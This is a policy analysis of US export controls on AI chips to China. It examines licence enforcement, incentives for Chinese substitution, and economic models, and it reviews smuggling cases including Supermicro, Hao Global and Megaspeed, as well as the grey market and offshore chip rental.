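Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that BIS has 20,000 hours a year to review 1,000 licence applications, or 20 hours each. Requiring licences for five more countries adds 3,000 applications, which cuts the time for each to 5 hours. If *h* hours of review give a chance of *h* ÷ (*h* + 20) of exposing a false applicant, that chance falls from 50 to 20 per cent. If an exposed applicant loses $40,000 a chip, the expected penalty for lying falls from $20,000 to $8,000 a chip. Smuggling through Malaysia becomes riskier, because BIS previously reviewed no applications there, but smuggling through the United Arab Emirates, where licences were already required, becomes safer. Some of the smuggling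 could return to countries that BIS had thought were under control.

BIS can reduce this problem by giving most of its time to suspicious applicants. The 2026 rule's exemption for American companies should also remove many easy applications. Even a hasty review creates a record that a prosecutor can use later. But BIS's enforcement budget is only $55 million a year, while CNAS estimated the profits from just three reported smuggling cases at about $140 million.

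Lind and Mastanduno (2025) argue in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that control regimes tend to add to their lists over time, which weakens enforcement and encourages members to defect. Their example is CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies controlled exports to the Soviet bloc.

CNAS suggests ways to make detection more likely without a proportional increase in reviewers. BIS could require companies to notify it whenever they export a controlled chip or transfer its ownership. Chip designers could add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. Congress could pay whistleblowers a share of any resulting penalties. These measures would apply to chips that had already cleared review, when spending more time on the application would not help.

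### How denial could build a rival industry

A Chinese AI company that can freely buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to buy weaker ones from Huawei. If Washington blocks the sale, Huawei gains a customer it could not have won by competing. The revenue pays for research and factories. As engineers make more chips, they learn to find and remove defects, so a larger share of the chips work. Programmers who have to use Huawei's chips adapt their software to them and report bugs, which makes the chips more useful to the next customer. If these gains are large enough, customers may stay with Huawei even when Nvidia is allowed to sell in China again.

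CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* emphasises how the controls affect Chinese companies that buy chips. For decades Beijing pressed these companies to buy Chinese chips, but they resisted because foreign chips were generally better. The controls gave them a commercial reason to buy domestic chips, since they might lose their foreign supply at any time. CSIS concludes that the controls may be achieving something that decades of Chinese industrial policy could not.

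American companies and their supporters also worry about lost sales. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero and warned that this would harm innovation (Ma, Wang and Zhu, *Trade War and Technology Rivalry*, 2025). Huang has a financial interest in the question, but companies with smaller markets do tend to spend less on research. ITIF (2025), a technology-policy think tank, argues that the controls give Chinese companies a stronger incentive to replace American suppliers and a larger market in which to do so.

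Supporters of the controls, such as FDD, reply that China's drive for self-reliance predates them. CSIS itself dates Beijing's most ambitious effort to 2014 and 2015, and puts public funding for it at about $150 billion so far. This timing is good evidence against the claim that the controls created the policy, but it is a weaker answer to CSIS's argument that Chinese customers largely ignored the policy until the controls arrived.

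Beijing can guarantee demand for domestic chips even if Washington allows American chip sales. CSIS reports that after the Trump administration approved sales of the H200, the Chinese government encouraged companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary". If Beijing keeps its market closed, American permission to sell does little to reduce the incentive to build substitutes. Permission matters more if Beijing's refusal is a negotiating tactic, as Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations believes.

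### Whether factories can expand

More demand leads to more chips only if somebody can make them. Output is the smaller of what customers want and what the industry can produce, and the industry's capacity depends on its tightest bottleneck:

output = min(demand, capacity)

capacity = min(what the processor supply allows, what the memory supply allows, what the packaging lines allow)

When demand already exceeds capacity, another order for Huawei chips raises their price or lengthens the queue. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025) argues that China is in this position because its chipmakers lack advanced equipment and enough high-bandwidth memory. The paper cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could make as many as 1.5 million AI processor dies (the bare pieces of silicon) in 2025 but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because of the memory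 shortage. If that estimate is right, more orders would not have increased Huawei's output that year.

Over a longer period, profits from higher prices can pay for new capacity. In *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, Bloomfield and Gordon (2026) accept that Nvidia's lost Chinese sales don't matter for innovation in the short run, because its suppliers are already working at full capacity. But they argue that companies plan their research and investment around the size of their future market. The same logic should apply to Huawei.

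Nvidia's suppliers can order more lithography machines from ASML, but SMIC cannot legally buy an extreme ultraviolet machine. China therefore has to spend money on inventing its own, which is slower and less certain than buying one. It may eventually succeed. CSIS mentions reports that scientists in a secure Shenzhen laboratory have developed such a machine with parts from older ASML equipment, although one laboratory machine is still far from a factory that makes millions of chips.

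The Takshashila Institution (2026), an Indian policy institute, argues that how well denial works depends on how much of the supply chain the controlling country holds and how much cooperation it can sustain from other countries. By that standard, denial should work better for extreme ultraviolet lithography machines than for finished chips that have already been sold once.

ICLE, a law and economics research centre, describes the dispute as being about how soon transformative AI will arrive and what Chinese chipmakers will be able to produce by then. Denial might deprive China of a lot of computing power for five years but leave it with a stronger chip industry afterwards. Someone who expects the decisive advances within three years will accept that tradeoff, but someone who expects them in fifteen probably won't.

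### What economic models add

Ma and colleagues have built the most detailed model of these incentives. In it, companies do more research when they expect larger profits, and a country learns more from the countries it imports from because ideas travel with goods. They estimated from trade and patent data that a 10 per cent increase in trade leads to about 3 per cent more patent citations, their measure of the flow of knowledge.

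They represent an export control as a tax on exports. It reduces competition for companies in the target country, which do more research as a result. But companies in the controlling country lose sales and do less, and fewer of their ideas reach the target. For two identical countries with no transport costs, a small export tax has these effects, in per cent for each 1 per cent of tax:

research in the target country: +(θ + α) ÷ 4

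research in the controlling country: −(2 + θ − α) ÷ 4

technology in both countries: −ξ(1 − α) ÷ 4

Here θ measures how readily buyers change suppliers when prices change, α is the share of spending that goes to the controlled industry, and ξ measures how much extra research improves technology. This example uses θ = 5 and ξ = 0.9, which are close to the values Ma and colleagues use for electronics, and an invented α of 0.2. The target's research rises by 1.3 per cent, the controlling country's falls by 1.7 per cent, and technology falls by 0.18 per cent in both. The target's technology gets worse even though it does more research, because it draws on the research of both countries and the total has shrunk. If ideas did not cross borders at all, the target's technology would improve.

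Ma and colleagues also ran a full version of the model with 23 sectors, calibrated to data for 2015 to 2019. In this version, a 30 per cent tax on American exports of dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses) to China raises research in several of the affected Chinese sectors. But in computers and electronics, which includes chips, Chinese research falls by 1.2 per cent and technology by 2.2 per cent. This counts against the indigenisation argument, since research does not rise as expected in the sector in dispute. In their 2026 revision, which has the same title, they again find that the controls slow technological progress in both countries.

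These results don't transfer directly to AI chips. A 30 per cent tax is much milder than a ban, and the electronics sector includes everything from televisions to laboratory instruments. The model also leaves out smuggling and limits on factory capacity. Most importantly, a Chinese engineer probably learns less about making chips from a finished H100 than from a lithography machine. If so, denying finished chips deprives China of less knowledge than the model implies, and the incentive to build substitutes matters more.

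Some of the knowledge might have stopped flowing anyway. Lam and Santacreu found in *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade* that technology flows are far more sensitive to geopolitical distance between countries than trade in goods is.

Another model, by Yoon and colleagues (2026), comes closest to combining diversion and indigenisation. In Ansari's summary, very strict controls can backfire by speeding up innovation in the rival country, while lax ones allow persistent circumvention. The best results come from well-calibrated enforcement with manageable compliance costs. That is plausible, but BIS can't use it to determine whether licences for Malaysia count as strict or lax.

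Theorists also disagree about when a technological leader should deny technology to other countries. In the model in *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers*, a leader has reason to block transfers when its lead is large, output is insecure and the other country has limited ability to absorb advanced technology. *International Cooperation in an Age of Technological Competition* argues that a leader whose technology is improving faster needs no trade ban, because it will win the market anyway. McGuire expects Nvidia's best chip to go from about five times as powerful as Huawei's to seventeen times by late 2027. That widening gap would support denial under the first argument but make it unnecessary under the second. However, the second argument is about commercial competition, and a government worried about military uses may not want its rival to have the chips even if Nvidia wins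 every sale.

### Who would build the substitutes?

People who warn that restrictions will create a rival industry may mean that China will build its own chips, that third countries will build theirs, or that third countries will buy from China. These outcomes have different causes and conditions.

China's incentive to build its own AI chips comes mainly from the controls on China itself. Licence requirements for exports to Malaysia add to that incentive only by reducing the number of foreign chips that Chinese companies can smuggle or rent. The main obstacle to building domestic substitutes is the limited capacity of Chinese factories.

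Third countries would find it much harder to build their own advanced chips. A Malaysian company could design an AI chip and hire TSMC to make it, but if the chip were powerful enough to fall under the controls, the foreign direct product rule would require a licence to bring it into Malaysia, just as for an Nvidia chip. A country could avoid this only by building an advanced factory without American technology, which China has not managed even with far more money. Chips below the control thresholds are a more realistic goal. Friendly countries may also have less incentive to develop substitutes, since Flynn, Levy and colleagues (2025) found that innovation responds particularly strongly to supply risks from geopolitical adversaries.

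A country such as Malaysia can buy Chinese chips without building its own factory, but only if China has chips to spare. McGuire argues that it has very few. Even on generous assumptions about Huawei's output in 2025, the 35,000 GB300 chips that the United States planned to sell to the United Arab Emirates that year equalled half of that output in processing power. McGuire also warns that if the United States sold chips to China, China could use them at home and export its own. ITIF has nearly the opposite concern, about buyers who can no longer rely on American supply. Both could be right at different times, with a shortage of Chinese chips limiting exports now and unreliable American supply helping Chinese sellers later. Beijing might also send a few thousand chips abroad for political reasons while its own companies are short of them, so a few well-publicised deals would not show that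 China can supply other countries at scale.

### How diversion and substitution affect each other

Smuggled Nvidia chips compete with Huawei's. A policy that stops smuggling therefore gives Chinese buyers more reason to order from Huawei. The effect could be large, since smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate.

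Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Chinese companies obtain 90,000 chips a year, of which 30,000 are smuggled, and that new licence requirements stop 20,000 of those. If domestic factories can expand, they may eventually supply another 20,000 a year. China then has a larger chip industry and as many chips as before, though the replacements may arrive later and be of lower quality. If the factories can't expand, Chinese companies get only 70,000 chips a year. The premium rises, so the remaining smugglers earn more on each chip, which encourages others to look for new routes.

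Licensing exports to third countries therefore reduces China's computing power most when the controls on chipmaking equipment also work. If those controls fail, licensing exports to Malaysia could mostly shift sales from smugglers to Huawei.

This reasoning applies to finished chips. Smuggled high-bandwidth memory has the opposite effect, because Huawei needs memory to make its own chips. The same is true of smuggled chipmaking tools and their spare parts. Intercepting any of these goods reduces diversion, but intercepting H100s helps Huawei find customers, while intercepting memory reduces what it can sell them.

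Substitution also affects diversion. Better Chinese chips would lower the premium for smuggled ones and drive some smugglers out of business, even without BIS enforcement. In the meantime, Beijing's efforts to make companies buy Chinese chips may increase smuggling. CyberScoop notes that there is a strong incentive to supply a closed Chinese market whose buyers want more powerful chips than China makes. Washington lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, but Beijing soon restricted imports of the chip. Epoch AI thinks the American decision may have reduced grey-market demand at first, but is unsure whether demand recovered when legal sales failed to resume.

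### What each theory predicts

| Theory | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Licences reduce diversion | Fewer chips reach China by all routes, and resale prices there rise | Smuggled volumes and prices in China hardly change |
| Displacement | Shipments fall in licensed countries and rise in unlicensed ones, or more Chinese companies rent chips | Shipments fall in licensed countries with no increase elsewhere |
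| Overstretched inspection | Reviews get shorter or slower, and more diverted chips come from approved buyers | Reviewers catch more false applicants despite the extra work |
| Denial builds Chinese industry | Chinese output grows faster than it would have without the controls, and customers stay when American chips return | Output follows its earlier trend, or customers leave as soon as they can |
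| Capacity limits substitution | Prices and waiting times for Chinese chips rise much faster than output | Output rises quickly after new restrictions |
| Third countries change suppliers | Countries that need licences install more non-American chips than similar countries that don't | They announce alternatives but keep installing American chips |

Prices in China may be the most useful evidence, because smuggling can decline for different reasons. American chips should become more expensive on the Chinese grey market if enforcement has improved, and cheaper if buyers have switched to Huawei or to licensed H200s. Data on resale prices are patchy and come mostly from dealers who have reason to exaggerate, but a count of seized or missing chips cannot distinguish between these explanations.

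## Court cases and investigations: the routes chips took

Court cases and official investigations provide the most detailed evidence of diversion, because police and prosecutors can obtain private invoices, bank transfers and messages. But most of what is public is still allegation. An investigation may end without charges. An American indictment means a grand jury, which normally hears only the prosecution, found enough evidence to justify a trial. A guilty plea is much stronger evidence because the defendant has admitted the offence.

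These cases also include only the schemes that somebody detected. American investigators are more likely to find a scheme that uses an American supplier or bank than one in which a Malaysian company buys servers from a Taiwanese assembler. Cases take years. The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, in 2024 but did not blacklist it until November 2026. A lack of cases about 2026 shipments therefore wouldn't mean that smuggling had declined, and a country that appears in no case may simply have had less scrutiny.

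| Case | Route | Amount | Status | Point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore fraud case | Singapore to Malaysia, then unknown | $390 million of servers | Alleged, with further charges in July and November 2026 | False end user |
| Hao Global | United States to China | At least $160 million, including failed attempts | Admitted in October 2025 | Unlicensed export |
| Alabama shipments | United States to China through Malaysia and Thailand | 400 A100s | Alleged in November 2025 | Re-export |
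| Supermicro employees | United States to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asia | $2.5 billion sold, of which $510 million allegedly reached China in three weeks | Alleged in March 2026 | Shell company |
| Earthmade Computer | Malaysia and Singapore | Over $300 million | Alleged in October 2026 | Re-export |
| Megaspeed | Malaysia and Indonesia, then possibly China | A gap of about 50,000 chips | Under investigation, no known charges | Under-filled data centre |

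The last column gives the main point at which the controls failed or allegedly failed. A buyer can lie about who will use the chips, or can be a shell company ordering them for someone else. Someone can re-export chips after a delivery that looked lawful, and a real data-centre company can buy more chips than it installs. Large schemes usually combine several of these methods.

### False end users in Singapore

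Singapore's fraud case concerns servers from Dell and Supermicro that went on to Malaysia. In Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025), the minister K. Shanmugam said that the servers might contain Nvidia chips, and that Singapore did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination and had asked Malaysia and the United States for help finding out. Epoch AI lists two sets of allegations that add up to the $390 million in the case: one involving about 5,600 H100s worth $140 million and a defendant called Li Ming, and one involving about 10,000 H100s worth $250 million and a company called Aperia.

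The case has grown since then. In July 2026 prosecutors charged four companies with giving false information about where the equipment would end up, according to ServerNews (2026), a Russian technology site. In November they charged another executive, a Chinese national, over the purchase of 917 servers, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If each server held eight chips, the purchase would have included about 7,300 chips.

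The charge is fraud, so prosecutors have to prove that the defendants lied to suppliers, but not that any chip reached China. Convictions would therefore show that false end users can get past a supplier's checks, without establishing where the servers went. That uncertainty matters when analysts include the case in a total of smuggled chips, as Epoch AI does after discounting for such doubts.

The Earthmade Computer case of October 2026 involves the same two countries and a similar amount, over $300 million. BIS did not require licences for ordinary buyers in either country until the following month.

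### Exports from the United States

The Hao Global case is the best established of these because the company's owner admitted the offence. Ward, a wire-service reporter, writes that Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. They had received more than $50 million from China and exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of controlled Nvidia chips in a scheme that began by November 2023.

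Far fewer chips may have reached China than the $160 million figure suggests. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI says 1,776 H100s are believed to have arrived there. At the $25,000 each assumed earlier, they would have cost about $44 million, just over a quarter of that figure. The wider investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, seized over $50 million of chips. Axios' *DOJ: 2 men detained over scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips to China* (2025) names two other men whom prosecutors accuse of joining the network: Fanyue Gong, a Chinese citizen living in New York, and Benlin Yuan, a Canadian. Hsu's plea does not prove the charges against them.

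In a smaller case, federal authorities arrested four men in November 2025 over chips that allegedly went from Alabama through Malaysia and Thailand to China, according to Fortune (2025). Prosecutors allege that two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025 delivered 400 A100s, the generation before the H100. The Department of Justice's *US citizens and Chinese nationals arrested exporting artificial intelligence technology* says that law enforcement stopped two more shipments, of ten supercomputers containing H100s and 50 separate H200s. The men allegedly received $3.89 million from China.

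The 400 A100s could do only about as much arithmetic as 126 H100s. Naming a Thai buyer would have let the exporters ship without applying to BIS for a licence, because ordinary sales to Thailand did not yet need one.

CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* describes another alleged scheme, which began in mid-2023. Prosecutors allege that two US citizens and a Hong Kong national conspired to buy servers from a California company and send them to China through a Thai company. CRN thinks the unnamed supplier is probably Supermicro.

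### The Supermicro indictment

The largest prosecution concerns people inside Supermicro, the California server maker. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, senior vice-president and board member, along with Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. According to the news agency UNB, Liaw got bail after his arrest in California, Sun was in custody awaiting a bail hearing, and Chang was still at large.

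Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang directed a Southeast Asian firm, called Company-1 in the indictment, to order about $2.5 billion of servers from 2024 onward. According to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*, servers assembled in the United States allegedly went to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan, then to Company-1, and then to China. Their chips included B200s and H200s, among Nvidia's best at the time.

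According to the indictment, Company-1 bought $2.5 billion worth of servers over the whole period. Prosecutors specifically allege that servers worth $510 million, sold between late April and mid-May 2025, went to China, as *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) explains. They also allege that Company-1 couldn't have stored or used all the servers it bought and that most of them went to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth went there.

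Even the smaller amount would buy enough chips to matter for training AI models. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips with the combined computing power of 141,000 H100s. At the same price per chip, $510 million would buy about 16,000 chips, equivalent to 29,000 H100s. With the efficiency assumed earlier, they could perform 10^25 operations in about ten days.

UNB reports that investigators told the court the defendants used fabricated documents and staged equipment for auditors. Blockport's *Three Tied to Super Micro, OBON Indicted in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026) adds that Supermicro paused shipments to the customer during an audit in October 2024, and that shipments later resumed and rose sharply in April and May 2025. If this is right, the audit delayed the alleged scheme but did not end it. An inspector who sees servers in a building on one day learns little about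 where they will be a month later, or about servers delivered in between.

Supermicro says it is cooperating with law enforcement (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China*). Blockport, a fairly weak source, reports that the press has identified Company-1 as the firm OBON and Alibaba as one of the Chinese recipients. Alibaba denied any business relationship with Supermicro or OBON and said it had not used restricted Nvidia chips in its data centres.

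On 24 August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors also charged nine people, including one Nvidia employee and two Supermicro employees, with illegally exporting AI servers to mainland China, according to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). If the charges in either country are proven, they weaken the assumption that sellers are honest and buyers have to deceive them. A dishonest sales manager could also falsify the reports that BIS relies on when it exempts American-owned buyers.

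Within days of the Supermicro indictment, Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren asked the Commerce Department to consider suspending licences for Nvidia chips going to China or to intermediaries in Southeast Asia. Their letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), named Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore and Vietnam. In November, BIS covered the first three, left out Vietnam, and added Indonesia and Brazil. Brazil appears in none of the cases described here. There is some evidence about Indonesia, but it comes from the investigation of Megaspeed.

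### Megaspeed and the missing 50,000 chips

Megaspeed, founded in Singapore in 2023, rents out AI chips in data centres across Southeast Asia. Nvidia approved the company within four days of its founding, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in the region, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). When reporters from The New York Times visited its Singapore office on a weekday for *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, they found two employees.

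The suspicion that its chips went to China comes largely from comparing two numbers. Malaysian and Indonesian customs records show that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. A data company called Big Trade Data compiled the records for Bloomberg, according to MEXC. More than half of the chips were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Nvidia, meanwhile, had visited Megaspeed's data centres and counted servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 chips:

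136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 chips, or 37 per cent of the imports

This gap could mean that Megaspeed sent the chips to China, but at least part of it could have an innocent explanation. Some chips may have been in warehouses, since a company can take delivery months before a data centre has the power and cooling to run them. Others may have arrived after Nvidia's visits or been at sites Nvidia didn't see. A server that entered Indonesia and later moved to Malaysia could appear in both countries' customs records. Megaspeed could also have returned or lawfully resold some of its stock.

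Electricity contracts would help distinguish between these possibilities. A server with eight B200s can draw about 14 kilowatts, so 50,000 B200s would need nearly 90 megawatts before cooling. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, leased 18 megawatts from the data-centre company DayOne. That is enough for about 10,000 B200s. Megaspeed has other sites, so a full list of its leases would be needed to show whether it ever had the power to run everything it bought.

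The count of 86,000 also has a weakness, because it came from Nvidia, which had sold billions of dollars of hardware to Megaspeed, the company it was inspecting. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also had a relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him and ran Megaspeed until 2025. An independent count would be more persuasive. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead what it calls a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026), but because Megaspeed is paying the firm, that count will not be fully independent either.

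The official investigation began well over a year before Bloomberg published the import figures in December 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) summarises a timeline that the Commerce and Justice departments released on 17 November 2026. Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents and Singaporean police inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

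In 2026, after a request from the FBI, Indonesian police searched the office of Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary and found server racks but no AI chips, as Soeriaatmadja (2026) reports in *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*. Nobody appeared to have unpacked the racks. An anonymous senior official alleged that most of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware had probably gone to Indonesia, and that investigators believed much of it had then gone to China, possibly by private jet.

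The empty racks are consistent with this account, but also with a project that stalled before its chips arrived. The private jets could explain only some of the gap, because an eight-chip server weighs about 130 kilograms. At that weight, 50,000 chips in complete servers would weigh roughly 800 tonnes and would have taken hundreds of flights. The official's account is also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's count, according to which most of the chips are in working data centres. Still, the search is the only specific public evidence for including Indonesia among the five countries.

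Better physical evidence emerged in late November 2026. Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that assembled the equipment, then traced the serial numbers to shipments it had made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). CNA's report of the same name (2026) puts the number of chips at 72. Gigabyte said that the server should not have been in Shanghai and that it did not know how the server got there.

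This is strong evidence that some chips sold to Malaysia reached China, because a serial number identifies a particular machine. It is weaker evidence about Megaspeed, because Gigabyte did not publicly connect its Malaysian customer to Megaspeed and shipped the equipment after Alice Huang left, which Megaspeed says happened in August 2025. Seventy-two chips would also account for less than 0.2 per cent of the gap.

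BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. It cited a "significant risk" of their "being or becoming involved" in diversion, a standard that does not require BIS to show that any diversion took place. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is an Alibaba subsidiary, according to press reports that Bot Mutiny summarises. Alibaba said Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use all legal means to protect its reputation.

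Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it cooperated with American inspections, but Huang told senators on 3 December that the company had blocked some of Nvidia's inspections. He also said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Malaysia's trade ministry is checking whether any chips that entered the country left it lawfully, Malaysiakini reported in *Miti: Companies linked to Nvidia scandal not in the clear* (2026). Nobody has publicly accounted for the 50,000 chips.

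Megaspeed could have broken American law even if every chip is still in Malaysia, because the licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies applies wherever they operate. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* describes Megaspeed as the former 7Road International, a Chinese gaming company with ties to the state. Nvidia denied in 2025 that Megaspeed had Chinese ties. If investigators show that Megaspeed's real parent was in China, its purchases from November 2023 onward would have needed licences, and the number of missing chips would matter much less to the legal case.

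### The market inside China

Reporters have also looked for banned chips on sale in China, where selling them is not illegal and dealers can advertise. Epoch AI summarises the main investigations. In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them, many of whom said they had dozens of chips available each month. A month later The New York Times found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11 of them. One vendor described orders of 200 to 300 chips, and another described an order of 2,000.

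The market seemed much larger a year later. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that over $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached Chinese buyers in the three months after Washington restricted the H20. The B200 had become the most sought-after chip and was widely available. One seller, Gate of the Era, had handled almost $400 million of the trade. Epoch AI estimates that $1 billion would have bought about 24,000 chips at grey-market prices, so Gate of the Era's share would be nearly 10,000.

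The three months covered by the Financial Times investigation overlap with the three weeks in which prosecutors say $510 million of Supermicro servers went to China. The newspaper also repeatedly mentions Supermicro products, along with some from Dell and Asus. The two investigations may therefore describe many of the same machines, first as they left the supply chain and then as they went on sale. The overlap makes both accounts more believable, but adding their figures together would be a mistake.

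A reporter who contacts dealers will miss any company that arranges its own imports. Dealers may also advertise chips they don't have, or claim large sales to impress a customer. The Financial Times reduced this problem by examining sales contracts and other documents and interviewing people in the trade. It also helps that two American newspapers independently found dozens of sellers in 2024, though neither could measure their combined sales.

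Some claims about Chinese demand far exceed the known supply. Bloomberg found investment approvals, tenders and company filings for data centres in Xinjiang, in western China, that would use about 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. American officials doubted that the companies could get that many. The documents show that companies planned to use banned chips and were willing to tell local authorities so, but not that anyone delivered the chips.

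Nvidia replied that a data centre could not run efficiently on smuggled products because the company would not service or support them. That is a real disadvantage, especially for Blackwell systems that link 72 chips in one liquid-cooled rack. But someone had installed the equipment in Shanghai, which reportedly had 72 chips. Buyers were also paying well above the normal price in 2025, which would be unlikely if the chips were useless without Nvidia's help.

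### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies also use American chips that never enter China. Chinese engineers reportedly carried 80 terabytes of training data to Malaysia. If the data was plain text, it would have been roughly 20 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the engineers could have brought enough for a full training run.

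Larger companies have more permanent arrangements. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, uses Blackwell chips in Malaysia through a Southeast Asian partner of Nvidia, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CNBC: ByteDance building AI chip capacity outside China using Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). MEXC reports that Megaspeed rents Nvidia chips to Alibaba at many of Megaspeed's sites. This is compatible with Alibaba's statement that it has not used restricted chips in its own data centres, because the sites belong to Megaspeed.

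Most of this was probably lawful before November 2026, because a locally owned company could buy the chips without a licence and BIS did not treat renting them out as an export. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that such rentals were still generally permitted, as long as the provider observed end-use restrictions and screened its customers against sanctions lists. Nvidia presented the rentals as a way to maintain American leadership in AI, according to Thairath Online.

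The New York Times was more cautious and called the offshore data centres a legal grey area. Its caution makes sense where a Chinese company secretly controlled the local owner, because the purchase then needed a licence. Renting to a military user could also break the law. Whether an arrangement was legal therefore depends on facts about ownership and use that usually aren't public.

Politicians often treat renting and smuggling chips as one problem, although companies that rented out their chips under the old rules were not evading those rules. At the December hearing, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of diverted chips and then reports of Chinese developers using chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and called the situation unacceptable (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).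 He has a point about national security, because both renting and smuggling give Chinese companies computing power.

Renting can also make smuggling harder to notice. A cloud company with big Chinese customers has a good reason to order tens of thousands of chips, so a large order from it doesn't look suspicious. An investigator therefore has to check whether the chips are in the data centre, as Nvidia tried to do at Megaspeed.

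### Nvidia's changing account

In May 2025 Huang said publicly that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. Prosecutors later alleged that $510 million of servers containing Nvidia chips were headed to China in the weeks around that statement. The Commerce Department also asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records that month. Huang may not have known about either matter when he spoke. But his claim was already wrong, because Singapore's fraud case and the 2024 newspaper investigations were public by then.

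After The New York Times published its investigation in October, Nvidia continued to maintain that Megaspeed was legitimate and had no ties to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. The two departments say Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list four months earlier. Nvidia may have been careful while an investigation was open, but customers and investors who read its public statements would not have guessed that it had stopped selling to the firm.

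In December 2025, an Nvidia spokesperson responded to Operation Gatekeeper by saying that millions of controlled chips were in service and that the company would work with the government and customers to prevent "second-hand smuggling", according to GDN Online. That phrase might describe a trade in old A100s, but it doesn't fit the Supermicro case, in which prosecutors allege that new servers with Nvidia's latest chips went to China soon after the manufacturer sold them.

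After the Supermicro indictment, Banks and Warren wrote that reporting available at the time had contradicted Huang's earlier denials (3DTested, *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China*). Huang changed his position under oath on 3 December 2026, telling Scott, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips had been smuggled into China.

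Huang maintained that Nvidia had followed the export rules and had not knowingly diverted anything. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, The Straits Times reported in *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). That explanation is plausible for a server that passes through an assembler, a distributor and a shell company before it disappears. It is less convincing for Megaspeed, which Nvidia had approved as a partner, supplied directly and inspected.

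## Customs records and statistical estimates: how many chips reached China

To account for the schemes that never reached court, researchers have looked for missing chips in customs records and built statistical models that scale up the known cases. Using the most detailed model, Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that about 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, largely because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Customs records don't depend on a guess about that share, but they have other problems.

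### The gap between Malaysian and Chinese records

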